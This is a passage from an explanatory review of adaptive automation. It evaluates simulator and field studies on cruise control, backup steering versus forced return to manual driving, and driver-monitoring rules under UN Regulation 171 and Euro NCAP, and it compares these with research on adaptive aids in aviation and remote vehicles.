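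### When drivers choose to use cruise control

If drivers adjust the level of automation sensibly themselves, there is less need for the car to do it for them. The simulator study by Halin and colleagues tested what drivers do when they can choose the level. Its 29 participants (22 men and 7 women, with an average age of about 32) each completed six drives of about eight minutes, in an order that varied between participants. The drives covered three traffic conditions of increasing complexity: 37 other vehicles, 80 vehicles, and 80 vehicles plus three zones of roadwork that closed lanes. Participants drove in each condition once normally and once while answering spoken sums such as 83 + 42 aloud, which imitated the mental demands of a difficult conversation.

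The table gives the average share of time they had adaptive cruise control on while the car was moving.

| Traffic | Without mental arithmetic | With mental arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 37 vehicles | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| 80 vehicles | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| 80 vehicles and roadwork | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Drivers had cruise control on for about 52% of the time in the simplest road setting and 42% in the most complex one, a statistically significant difference (p = .022). Distracting them with mental arithmetic made no detectable difference (p = .947), with average use across the three settings at 48.4% of the time without the arithmetic and 48.3% with it. Neither factor significantly changed how often drivers switched cruise control on, which averaged three or four times per trip.

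This doesn't seem to be because the drivers failed to notice the distraction. After each trip they rated how complicated it had been to drive safely, and their ratings were clearly higher when they had done arithmetic. In the most complex setting, the average rating rose from 3.4 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Some said they had used cruise control to help manage everything at once. They also said it was difficult to switch on in complex traffic, especially when distracted. These two tendencies may have partly canceled out in the average use of cruise control. If so, some drivers already use automation to cope with distraction, while others might benefit from a car that switches it on for them.

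More than doubling the traffic, from 37 vehicles to 80, barely changed the use of cruise control. Use dropped when the researchers added roadwork, where the speed limit fell from 90 to 70 km/h. The simulated cruise control couldn't read speed limits, so drivers who kept it on had to lower the set speed themselves. They may have been avoiding that extra work more than responding to complexity in general.

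The simulator's brake pedal also did not work while cruise control was on, so drivers had to press a button before they could brake. In a real car, braking normally switches cruise control off. The simulator's design could have made people reluctant to use cruise control where they expected to brake, and participants did say that they avoided it near traffic lights and turned it off at highway exits. The drop in cruise control use in complex traffic might therefore be smaller in a real car.

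### Whether the drivers chose well

Halin and colleagues also measured how much the car wandered from side to side in its lane, excluding lane changes. It wandered less with cruise control on, by about 15 cm in the simplest setting and 22 cm in the middle one. In the most complex setting, the difference was about 9 cm and not statistically significant (p = .069). Drivers used cruise control least where it had the smallest measured benefit, as one would expect if they were choosing sensibly.

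The benefit didn't differ significantly between distracted and undistracted driving, so on this measure there is no clear sign that drivers were wrong to use cruise control equally in both. Halin and colleagues suggest that a car that adapted to distraction might still improve performance, but they didn't test one, so the study can't show whether it would do better than the drivers did.

There are also two reasons for caution about the lane-keeping results. First, drivers chose when to use cruise control and tended to use it on the highway and avoid it in town, so part of the apparent benefit may come from the easier road. Second, drivers also kept the car steadier in its lane while doing mental arithmetic, as earlier studies had found. Mental arithmetic probably doesn't make driving safer, so a steadier lane position is not enough to show that cruise control does.

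Drivers exceeded the speed limit much more often with cruise control on, because it drifted slightly above the set speed or because they had set it a little too high. When the researchers allowed a 5% margin, drivers stayed within the limit slightly more often with cruise control on than off. Whether using cruise control counts as a good choice can therefore depend on whether slightly exceeding the limit counts as speeding.

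### Switching on real roads

Drivers also took account of the road in studies outside the simulator. Halin and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Wu and Boyle, in which drivers tended not to use adaptive cruise control on city streets with traffic lights. They also cite a study of everyday driving by Orlovska and colleagues (2020), in which the use of assistance features depended on the combination of driver, system and surroundings.

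Gershon and colleagues (2021) also studied everyday driving, tracking how drivers moved between Levels 0, 1 and 2. Drivers changed level often, and not necessarily to avoid an immediate danger. Often the system's abilities didn't match what they expected or preferred. A driver might, for example, turn off cruise control because it leaves a larger gap than they like. Automation that adapts only to driver state and road conditions doesn't measure such preferences, so it could override them, for example by turning cruise control back on because traffic is heavy. In the simulator study, too, some of the nine people who didn't regularly use assistance features in their own cars said they wanted full control. Others forgot to switch the features on, and a reminder might be enough for them.

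Neither of the two studies of everyday driving looked at how distraction affects these choices, so the finding that it has no effect comes only from the simulator experiment. The result could be different on real roads, because drivers can often decide when to make a phone call, while the simulator participants had to answer the sums when the voice read them out. Drivers might switch on cruise control before calling, or wait for a quieter stretch of road.

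## When the driver is inattentive: should the car take over or hand back control?

A driver who is about to make a phone call can switch on cruise control first, but one who is already reading a message may not think of it. Supporters of adaptive automation most want the car to act by itself in the second case, but they disagree about what it should do. With backup automation, the person drives, and the automation steps in when they stop paying attention, which could mean looking at a phone for two seconds. With a forced return to manual, the automation drives, and the same lapse switches it off.

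### The case for taking over

Cabrall and colleagues cite a study of everyday driving in which cars wandered more within their lane when drivers spent more time looking away from the road. A warning may bring the driver's eyes back, but drivers can ignore warnings, and some hazards are too sudden for a warning to help. Backup automation keeps the car in its lane until the driver is watching the road again.

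Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, argue that the car should sometimes overrule the driver. Many researchers hold that a person should always have the final say over a machine. Inagaki and Itoh accept this as a general aim, but they think the right answer depends on the field, and that safety can justify an exception in driving. Cars move fast in dense traffic, and ordinary drivers can misread a situation or respond too late to a warning.

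How much authority the car then needs depends on how much time there is. Inagaki and Itoh use Thomas Sheridan's ten-point scale of computer authority, which is separate from the SAE levels. At point 4 the computer suggests an action, at 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it, and at 7 it acts and reports afterwards. A veto period can use up the time in which braking would still help, while acting without warning can startle the driver. In 1997, Inagaki, Itoh and a colleague therefore added point 6.5, at which the computer tells the person what it is going to do and does it immediately.

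They give two examples, both with a driver who is stuck behind a slow car and wants to move into the left lane:

- The driver sees a fast car go past and starts to steer left, without noticing another one close behind it. The car warns the driver and at the same moment makes the steering wheel heavy, which the driver can still overcome, or blocks the turn completely.
- The driver keeps checking the mirrors for a gap and pays little attention to the slow car ahead. The car silently prepares its emergency brake. If the slow car brakes hard, the driver's car brakes and gives a warning at once. If nothing happens, the car cancels the preparation and the driver never finds out.

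Drivers changing lanes have to look away from the car ahead to check their mirrors. Because this is necessary rather than careless, it makes sense for the automation to help during the check and not discourage it.

Inagaki and Itoh report that interventions like these improved safety appreciably in preliminary simulator experiments, but they give no figures. Some participants disliked the interventions when they couldn't tell what the car was trying to do, even though there were far fewer accidents.

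The argument for the car taking over is that an inattentive driver can't act in time. It is strongest for actions that last a few seconds and prevent a crash, and weaker for automation that steers for as long as the driver looks at a phone. A driver who is texting can usually look up when asked, so the argument applies only after the driver has ignored the request. If the driver has fallen asleep, it applies already.

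### The case for handing back

Forced return is meant to discourage drivers from becoming inattentive, though it looks perverse because it gives the steering to someone who isn't looking. Level 2 automation needs the driver to supervise it. If it stays on while the driver reads a message, the driver learns that reading messages is fine, whereas if it switches off, the driver loses the convenience they turned it on for.

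Backup automation creates the opposite incentive, since a driver who wants the car to steer only has to look away. A Level 2 system needs a driver to supervise it, but a backup would give it sole control when the driver isn't watching. According to Cabrall and colleagues, the assumption behind backup automation is that even imperfect automation is better than a driver who can't see the road. That is plausible for lane-keeping on a well-marked highway but doubtful at a busy roundabout.

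The first fatal crash between a Tesla on Autopilot and a truck, in May 2016, also pushed carmakers toward handing control back to inattentive drivers. After the crash, US accident investigators recommended that manufacturers get better at sensing whether drivers are engaged and limit the automation to the conditions it was meant for. Cabrall and colleagues see a return to manual driving as one such safeguard. In their own unpublished overview of Level 2 systems in 2017 models, handing back control was a common response to an inattentive driver.

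### A simulator test of both designs

Cabrall and colleagues used the gaze experiment described earlier to compare the two designs with ordinary manual steering. Their 31 participants, 25 men and 6 women with an average age of 26, sat at a desktop monitor with a gaming steering wheel. The simulated road had two lanes, a few gentle bends and no other traffic. The car kept to 70 km/h by itself in all three conditions, so the participants only had to steer. After a practice run of about three minutes, each participant drove for just under six minutes in each condition, in an order that varied.

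Six times per drive, a beep signaled drivers to change a CD. They had to stop the player, take out the disc, put in another from the bottom of a stack, press play and tidy the stack, all with the right hand. They had to look at what their hand was doing, and to earn full points they had to finish within 25 seconds. The instructions said that staying in the center of the lane always came first.

As before, the backup took over the steering after the driver had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds and gave it back after the driver had looked at the screen for 4.5 seconds. Forced return reversed this, so the driver got the steering after looking away for 1.5 seconds. The car traveled 29 meters in that time.

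The table gives medians, except for the share of automated driving and the number of people who preferred each condition. Lane error is the distance between the car and the center of its lane.

| | Manual | Backup | Forced return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with automated steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average lane error, whole drive | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average lane error while steering by hand | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
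| Largest lane error | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Self-rated workload | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| CD task score, out of 10 | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
| Preferred by | 8 people | 22 people | 1 person |

Forced return had by far the lowest average error because the automation did most of the steering and made almost no errors. Drivers steered only 24% of the time, and multiplying their error of 0.71 m by 0.24 gives 0.17 m, close to the measured 0.18 m. The same calculation for the backup, 0.42 m times 0.78, gives 0.33 m. The average therefore depends much more on how long the automation was on than on how well drivers steered when it was off.

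A single large error can cause a crash, so the largest error matters more for safety. The lanes were 5 m wide, so an error of 2.5 m put the middle of the car on the line. With forced return, the median driver's largest error exceeded 2.5 m, leaving more than half of the car outside the lane. In manual driving, the middle of the car came almost exactly to the line. Even with the backup, the largest error of 1.67 m would put the side of a 2 m wide car slightly over the line.

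The largest error was significantly smaller with the backup than with forced return or manual driving (p < .001). It was larger with forced return than with manual driving, but this difference (p = .044) did not meet the strict significance threshold of .005 that Cabrall and colleagues used. The evidence that a backup helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that forced return is worse than manual driving.

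The error while steering by hand was significantly higher with forced return than in manual driving, but this doesn't settle the question, because the conditions differed in how often people were distracted while steering. With forced return, people steered by hand mostly while changing a CD, whereas with the backup they steered mostly while they weren't, and in manual driving they did both. Some of the gap between 0.42 m and 0.71 m is therefore the difference between attentive and distracted steering. Cabrall and colleagues suggest other reasons why hand steering was better with the backup than in manual driving. The automation had already centered the car before returning control, and drivers may have felt more at ease knowing they had support.

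People also rated driving with forced return as much work as steering the whole way, even though they steered for only a quarter of the drive. They had little to do until the beep, and then had to change the CD and steer at the same time. Most preferred the backup, although three of the 13 people who left comments said they would rather switch control themselves.

### How far the result depends on the setup

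The automation in this experiment never failed and there was nothing on the road to hit, so the experiment couldn't test the main danger of using automation as a backup, which is that it makes a mistake while nobody is watching. The result shows that a perfect steering system keeps a car in its lane better than a person who is looking at a CD player, but not how often a real system would have to fail before that advantage disappeared.

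The simulator's steering also made forced return look worse than it might be in a real car. The steering wheel didn't turn with the simulated wheels during automated driving, so it could be off-center when the driver got control back. The simulated steering then jumped to match it. Cabrall and colleagues think this may explain some of the largest errors. The same jump could happen with the backup, but there the driver was normally looking at the screen and could correct it.

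The warning was also poor. A bar on the dashboard turned yellow 0.75 seconds before the automation switched off, while the driver was looking at the CD player. A real car can sound an alarm or vibrate the seat before handing back control, and many drivers would then look up before they had to steer.

The experiment also gave forced return little chance to discourage distraction, as its supporters hope it will. Participants had to change the CDs when they heard a beep, and the experimenter told them their score after each drive. On a real road, a driver who keeps losing the automation can decide to leave the phone alone. Six minutes of driving with compulsory distractions can't show whether people would learn to do this over several weeks.

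The experiment does show a side effect of the backup. Between about 3 and 12 seconds after the beep, people were more likely to be looking away from the screen with the backup than in the other conditions. In manual driving and with forced return, they had to check the road to stay in the lane, whereas the backup let them concentrate on the CDs. They also scored slightly but significantly higher on the task with the backup. This could be an advantage if the driver has to do the task anyway and finishes it sooner. But if the backup makes people more willing to start such tasks, or to spend longer on them, it increases the inattention it is meant to protect against.

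Drivers also seemed to look away slightly more with forced return than in manual driving, which is the opposite of its purpose. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they know that nothing else can steer. The evidence for this difference is weak, because they don't report a statistical test of it and they counted moments when the eye tracker lost the driver's eyes as looking away.

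One way to reduce the side effect is to hide the backup, since people are less likely to rely on help they never notice. Cabrall and colleagues raise the possibility that drivers don't need to know when it is working, as with electronic stability control. In Inagaki and Itoh's example, the car similarly prepares the emergency brake without telling the driver. This could work for small steering corrections or slightly earlier braking, but a driver would surely notice if the car took over all the steering for ten seconds. Hiding such a change could also mislead the driver about who is steering.

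The simple trigger had its own problems. After the beep, about ten seconds and nearly 200 meters passed before roughly 90% of participants had switched to the other mode. Some distracted participants glanced back and forth so quickly that they never looked away for 1.5 seconds at a time, so the backup never came on for them.

### What cars and rules do in 2026

Current rules combine the two approaches. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. They have to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. In its original version, the regulation sets these maximum times for a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h and doesn't look back:

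| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over the steering, or steering and speed, immediately |
| 18 seconds | Started to bring the car to a safe stop |

A manufacturer can design the system to act earlier or skip stages. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 140 meters before the system must make its first request and 500 meters before it must begin the stop. While a warning is active, the system may not start a lane change or any other maneuver.

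The instruction at 13 seconds resembles forced return, except that under the regulation the car makes a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond, whereas the automation in the experiment let go whether or not the driver was ready. If the system can propose or start lane changes, it must also be able to move toward a slower or emergency lane on a highway when this is safe. After more than one such intervention, the car must lock the driver out of the system until they next start the car.

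Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) also rewards several kinds of backup. Euro NCAP rates new cars for safety, and manufacturers can ignore its protocols, but their cars then score lower. The protocol's distraction categories include a single look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds and repeated glances away that total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The rule on repeated glances would catch the drivers that the experiment's simple trigger missed.

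The rewarded responses depend on the driver's state:

- For a distracted driver, the collision warning or automatic brake has to act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive one. At 100 km/h that is worth about 5.6 meters. This must apply within a second of the driver looking away. Lane support can also become more sensitive, and it should stay in the background while the driver is attentive.
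- For a driver who falls asleep, with eyes closed for 3 seconds or more, the car can either make both kinds of support more sensitive or switch on adaptive cruise control and lane centering together. The latter is full backup automation, much like the version in the experiment but with speed control as well. The same choice applies to a microsleep of 1 to 2 seconds.
- For an unresponsive driver, the car has to keep its lane and distance while it slows to a stop or to less than 10 km/h. A driver counts as unresponsive after failing to look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or after 6 seconds with closed eyes.

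A driver who keeps looking at a phone could therefore count as unresponsive after six or seven seconds. By then, a car using the UN regulation's maximum times would have issued only one request for the driver to look up.

The earlier braking is close to a hidden backup. It protects a distracted driver a little more without doing any of the everyday driving, so the driver has little reason to look away more. The sleeping driver needs more help, and rewarding inattention is less of a concern because few people fall asleep at the wheel on purpose.

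When assisted driving is already on, Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives bonus points to cars that lock the driver out of it for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. The car has to do this in a way the driver can control. The incentive is weak, though, because the bonus is worth 4 points in a category capped at 20, and a car can earn all 20 without it. If the driver falls asleep with assistance on, the protocol gives points for a warning combined with, for example, a longer gap to the car ahead, but not for switching assistance off.

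According to the owner's manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a cabin camera checks that the driver is watching the road and has a hand free to take over. A driver who ignores a series of warnings loses the system for the rest of the drive and has to steer. If the driver doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a complete stop. Five lockouts lead to a week's suspension of the system, but a lockout stops counting toward the five after three and a half days if the driver doesn't get another. Cruise control and the safety features stay available throughout.

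The journalist Timothy B. Lee described experiencing such a lockout in *A Tesla Model Y put me in the self-driving penalty box* (2024). He was in his third hour of testing the software around San Francisco when the car began to beep loudly and persistently. The screen displayed a notice that automated steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive and an instruction to steer.

These designs avoid the worst feature of forced return, because the car stays under control while the driver is inattentive and the driver loses the automation as a penalty only once they are able to drive again. This seems better than either design in the experiment, at least for distraction. A lockout makes sense for drivers who text, because they can choose to stop, but it makes much less sense for drivers who can't stay awake. Euro NCAP's lockout counts only distractions, but the UN regulation's applies after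 repeated failures to respond, whatever caused them. Somebody who has twice failed to respond because of illness or exhaustion probably shouldn't be driving, yet the rule takes away the assistance and still lets them drive manually.

There is little public evidence on how well the whole sequence works. In January 2026, China's representative in the UN working party on automated vehicles asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier version of Regulation 171 was safe enough before it was extended. According to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the head of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to fix safety problems. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation.

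The UN adopted those amendments in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). They let the car start maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation and let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Norway had welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would make assisted driving too similar to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

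That objection applies to both approaches, because each depends on detecting that the driver is inattentive. The systems in the experiment responded only to where people looked. Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that its monitoring may miss an inattentive driver and may alert an attentive one. A driver absorbed in a hands-free phone call while looking at the road could get neither the backup nor the penalty.

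## Results from aircraft, remote vehicles and other work outside the car

To show that adapting helps, a study of adaptive automation in aircraft or remote vehicles has to compare the adaptive aid with one that is always on, or with one that comes on whether or not the person needs it. If people do better with the adaptive aid than with no aid, this may only show that the aid is useful, and leaving it on all the time might have worked just as well.

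The simulator test of backup automation had no condition in which the automation stayed on throughout. Since the automation made almost no errors, leaving it on would presumably have kept the car in its lane best.

### Help for operators who miss changes

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, included a non-adaptive aid. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each ran twelve five-minute missions with a simulated uncrewed aircraft and a simulated ground vehicle. They had to identify targets that the aircraft found, deal with the ground vehicle whenever it stopped, answer radio messages addressed to them, and press the space bar when an icon on the map moved, which happened eight times per mission. Busy people miss many such changes, so the researchers used these responses to judge whether an operator was keeping up.

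The aid was software that identified the aircraft's targets. In the static condition, it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on halfway only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes. The table shows results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated for the whole mission.

| | No aid | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
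|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both aids were clearly better than none. Participants noticed more changes with the adaptive aid than with the static one (p < .02) and had a lower workload (p < .001), but they did not do significantly better on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that adapting the aid has a benefit beyond that of having one.

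However, the adaptive and static aids hardly differed in practice. In the harder missions, all 16 people missed enough changes to trigger the adaptive aid. In the easier ones, three people didn't trigger it the first time and one didn't the second time. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the same aid came on at the same moment as in the static condition.

Parasuraman and colleagues report that the results were the same when they left out the people who hadn't triggered the aid. But without those people, the two conditions gave the same treatment, so adapting can't have caused the difference between them. The difference may have been chance, since each person saw only 16 changes per condition in the second halves of the missions, and the gap was between two and three changes. The experiment is good evidence that identifying targets automatically frees up attention, but it provides very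 little evidence about the effects of adapting.

### Air traffic control

*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues in which experienced controllers handled simulated airport arrivals. The software being tested calculated flight paths, detected conflicts and suggested solutions. The controllers worked without it, with it on all the time, and with it on only in heavy traffic. Their mental workload increased least in the third condition.

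In this study the adaptive aid was actually off for part of the time, so the result is evidence that adaptive help is better than constant help. The amount of traffic triggered the aid, so the system is more like a car that responds to the road than one that responds to the driver. The result also concerns workload, and a controller who feels less burdened doesn't necessarily keep aircraft apart more reliably.

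Kaber and colleagues also cite several studies from 1993 to 1996 in which adaptive automation improved monitoring and tracking compared with static automation and manual control. In their own experiment, students did a simulated air traffic task with adaptive automation applied to different parts of the work. The students coped better when the automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analyzed information or made decisions. This is mildly encouraging for cars, because steering and speed control are actions. The experiment's overall support for adaptive automation came only from a comparison with manual control.

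*Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making* describes a system that assesses the quality of a controller's decisions so that it can step in before workload rises. The system improved efficiency and safety, but the same limitation applies because the comparison was again with manual control.

### Switching tasks by brain activity

In the 1990s, NASA researchers tried to adapt automation to the operator's state directly. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, recorded brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. The signal contains waves of different frequencies. Beta waves tend to be stronger when someone is alert, and the slower alpha and theta waves when someone is relaxed or drowsy. Of the measures the team tried, this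 one reflected engagement in the task best:

engagement = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

With made-up values of 6 for beta, 8 for alpha and 4 for theta, engagement is 0.5. If the person becomes more alert, so that beta rises to 9 while alpha and theta fall to 6 and 3, engagement doubles to 1.

The system used the engagement measure to change how much of the work was manual. Under negative feedback, it gave the person more to do by hand when engagement fell and less when it rose. Under positive feedback, it did the reverse, so a disengaged person got even less to do. A measure that tracks engagement should produce stable behavior under negative feedback and unstable behavior under positive feedback, and Pope and colleagues used this test to choose between the candidate measures.

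This tested the measure and doesn't show that people did their tasks better than they would have with constant automation. *A Bio-Cybernetic System for Adaptive Automation* reports that a similar system could moderate people's engagement while they did one or several simulated cockpit tasks, but that doesn't show that they performed better either.

In a 1997 experiment that Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001) cite in *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques*, adaptive allocation significantly improved performance only when workload was very low or very high. If driving is similar, most of the changes a car makes to its level of automation on an ordinary trip at moderate workload would do little to improve performance.

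Like a forced return to manual driving, NASA's thermostat gives work to people who have disengaged. This makes more sense for a bored operator than for a distracted one. Steering might wake up a bored driver, but it would add to the workload of a driver who is reading a message and already has too much to do.

### When the aid relieves the wrong thing

*Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012), a doctoral dissertation, reported a less favorable result. Taylor and colleagues published its results as an article in 2013. Sixty students each operated a simulated robot vehicle in a town. They steered it along a route with a joystick, watched its video for armed people, and watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved. Steering was easy, but the other two tasks were visually demanding. The map task alternated between easy periods,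 with about four changes a minute, and hard periods, with about ten.

One group had an aid that beeped whenever the map changed, and the other had an aid that steered the vehicle. The experiment compared adaptive help with constant help in both groups. Each person did two 24-minute runs with the aid always on and two in which it switched on and off according to the difficulty of the map task.

| | Beep, always on | Beep, adaptive | Steering aid, always on | Steering aid, adaptive |
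|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes correctly identified | 59.7% | 50.3% | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| Threats detected | 71.6% | 77.2% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Heart rate variability, change from rest | −2.1 | +3.3 | +17.5 | +11.2 |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 66.3 | 63.9 |

Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to fall as workload rises. By this measure, adapting the beep lowered workload and adapting the steering aid raised it. Both effects were small but statistically significant.

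Taylor explains this with the psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that people have separate mental resources for things like seeing, hearing and moving. Help is useful if it relieves the overloaded resource. The beep let people notice changes by ear when their eyes were busy. The steering aid relieved their hands, which had little to do, so switching it on and off was only a distraction.

The comparison between the two aids fits this theory. People with the beep identified 55% of changes on average, and those with the steering aid 42%. This is a weak test, though, because the beep told people when a change had happened. The beep group also rated their effort higher than the steering group did, possibly because the beeps made them aware of changes they would otherwise have missed without knowing it.

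The evidence about adapting is much weaker because of when the aid switched. It switched three minutes after the difficulty changed, to imitate the time a system might need to detect a change in the operator, but most periods of constant difficulty lasted only six minutes. Under this schedule, the adaptive aid was on for six of the 12 hard minutes in each run and six of the 12 easy ones. Switching the aid by a timer, regardless of difficulty, could have matched it to the difficulty equally well.

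The experiment in effect compared having an aid all the time with having it half the time. That difference could explain the heart data without the theory. People whose steering aid was on for half the run had to steer for the other half, which is more work than never steering, and people who heard fewer beeps had fewer prompts to respond to.

Performance was also mixed. The dissertation calls the adaptive steering aid "clearly detrimental". With it, people identified 2.5 percentage points fewer map changes than when the aid was always on, but they detected 2.3 points more threats. Across both groups, adapting significantly worsened performance on the map task and significantly improved threat detection. People may have divided their attention differently rather than simply performed worse.

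Neither aid ever failed, which favored leaving an aid on. An experiment with perfect automation can measure how much worse people do with less help, but not whether people with less help cope better when the automation fails.

### What a meta-analysis adds

Johnson combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 in a meta-analysis, which should be less affected by chance than single experiments with 16 or 60 people. Effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. A g of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of people without it.

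| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but no figures given |

Johnson calls the effect on workload large, although an effect size of 0.5 is usually considered medium. "Safety" here mostly means situation awareness and responses to failures in a laboratory, because few studies could measure accidents.

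The inclusion rules make these averages hard to use. A study counted as adaptive whether the system or the user changed the level of automation, and the comparison could be static automation or manual control. The averages combine all four comparisons, including adaptable automation, where the user changes the level, with manual control. They can't show that adapting the level works better than keeping it constant, or that the system should choose the level instead of the user, although supporters of adaptive automation might cite them for the second claim.

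The numbers are also difficult to check. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies, and its reference list has only 22 entries, several of which are theoretical. Johnson describes methods for measuring how much the effects varied between studies but doesn't report the variation, so the effects could be similar in every study, or large in some and harmful in others. All three confidence intervals are exactly 0.5 wide, which would be unlikely for outcomes with different amounts of data and suggests that the figures are approximate.

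Johnson concludes that adaptive automation works best if it responds to the person's state or to events, explains its changes, and lets the user override it quickly. These recommendations are sensible, and individual studies support some of them, but the paper gives no separate effect sizes for different triggers or levels of explanation. Johnson also calls for open data from each study so that researchers can analyze such factors, which suggests that the question is still open.

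*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), another review, found only 13 articles from a decade of aviation research that had used adaptive automation. The team searched for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory and found 2,555 records, of which 133 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant work. Most of the remaining articles that had not used adaptive automation were reviews or design proposals. The 13 systems were too different to compare directly, so the team collected the articles' recommendations instead of estimating an average effect.

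### Explaining the change and asking for consent

The same laboratory then tested two of the most common recommendations, which are to show people what the automation is doing and to let them approve changes. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators do four simulated cockpit tasks at once: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on a target, and managing fuel.

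The system estimated workload with a computer model of the tasks in progress, because the researchers thought that sensing it from the body in real time was not yet feasible. When the estimate got too high, the system could take over a task, and when it got too low, it could give one back. Each aviator did a ten-minute session with each combination of two features:

- **Display.** The transparent version had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching. The opaque version only had switches showing which tasks were automated.
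- **Handoff.** In the voluntary version, a switch changed color to suggest a change, and the aviator decided. In the forced version, the system made the change and the aviator couldn't reverse it.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
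| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Voluntary handoffs had a fairly clear benefit, with better understanding under both displays. Aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. The researchers interpret this as greater trust, although questionnaire ratings of trust didn't differ significantly. Part of the gain in understanding may come from the questions, since one was about which tasks had recently been automated, and this is easier to answer for someone who switched the automation on.

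The conclusion about displays is much less convincing. Vogl and colleagues say the transparent display increased workload and made multitasking worse, and they recommend opaque displays as the default. But in the averages they report, multitasking was better with the transparent display, and anticipation was much better. Only understanding was better with the opaque one. Self-rated workload was almost the same in all four conditions. Unless there is a mistake in the reported averages or their scoring, the results don't support hiding the explanation.

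Every condition in this experiment was adaptive, so the results can help in choosing between adaptive designs, but they can't show that any of them is better than a fixed division of work.

### What carries over to driving

Taylor's idea of matching help to the overloaded resource probably transfers best to cars, because it depends on how tasks compete and not on the type of vehicle. Changing a CD takes the eyes and a hand, and automated steering relieves both. A driver in a difficult hands-free conversation has hands and eyes available, so automated steering may help little, and holding back the call could be more useful. Someone looking for a gap at a busy junction needs help with seeing, such as a blind-spot warning, but a single workload score can't distinguish this driver from the other two.

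The timing of these systems transfers to cars much less well. Parasuraman and colleagues watched each operator for two and a half minutes before deciding whether to help. A car at 100 km/h travels more than four kilometers in that time. Their trigger also relied on operators missing several changes, whereas a driver who misses one pedestrian may hit them. A car has to act on a few seconds of evidence, which makes false alarms and missed cases more likely.

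The Army aviators were also better trained than most drivers. They had an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Before the experiment, they had to score at least 60% on every task, and they practiced with all four versions of the system. They had learned what a red or green switch meant and could expect the automation to take tasks away and give them back. Someone who has just picked up a rental car may not know that the steering can switch itself on. Ordinary drivers may therefore do worse with forced handoffs than the aviators did.

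Voluntary handoffs suit changes that a car can detect in advance. With roadwork two kilometers ahead, a car at highway speed has about 70 seconds to suggest that the driver take over steering and to wait for an answer. A driver who is looking at a phone while the car drifts out of its lane may not notice the suggestion.

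## Does adding the road situation to driver state improve decisions?

Systems that have only a few seconds to judge whether a driver needs help usually rely on where the driver is looking. Those in the CD-changing experiment did this with one time limit for the whole drive. But a two-second look at a phone can be harmless on an empty, straight road and dangerous at a junction. A limit short enough for junctions will keep triggering needlessly on straight roads and annoy drivers, while one that suits straight roads will be too slow at junctions. A system that also took account of the road could avoid both problems, provided it judged the road correctly.

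### How much attention is enough

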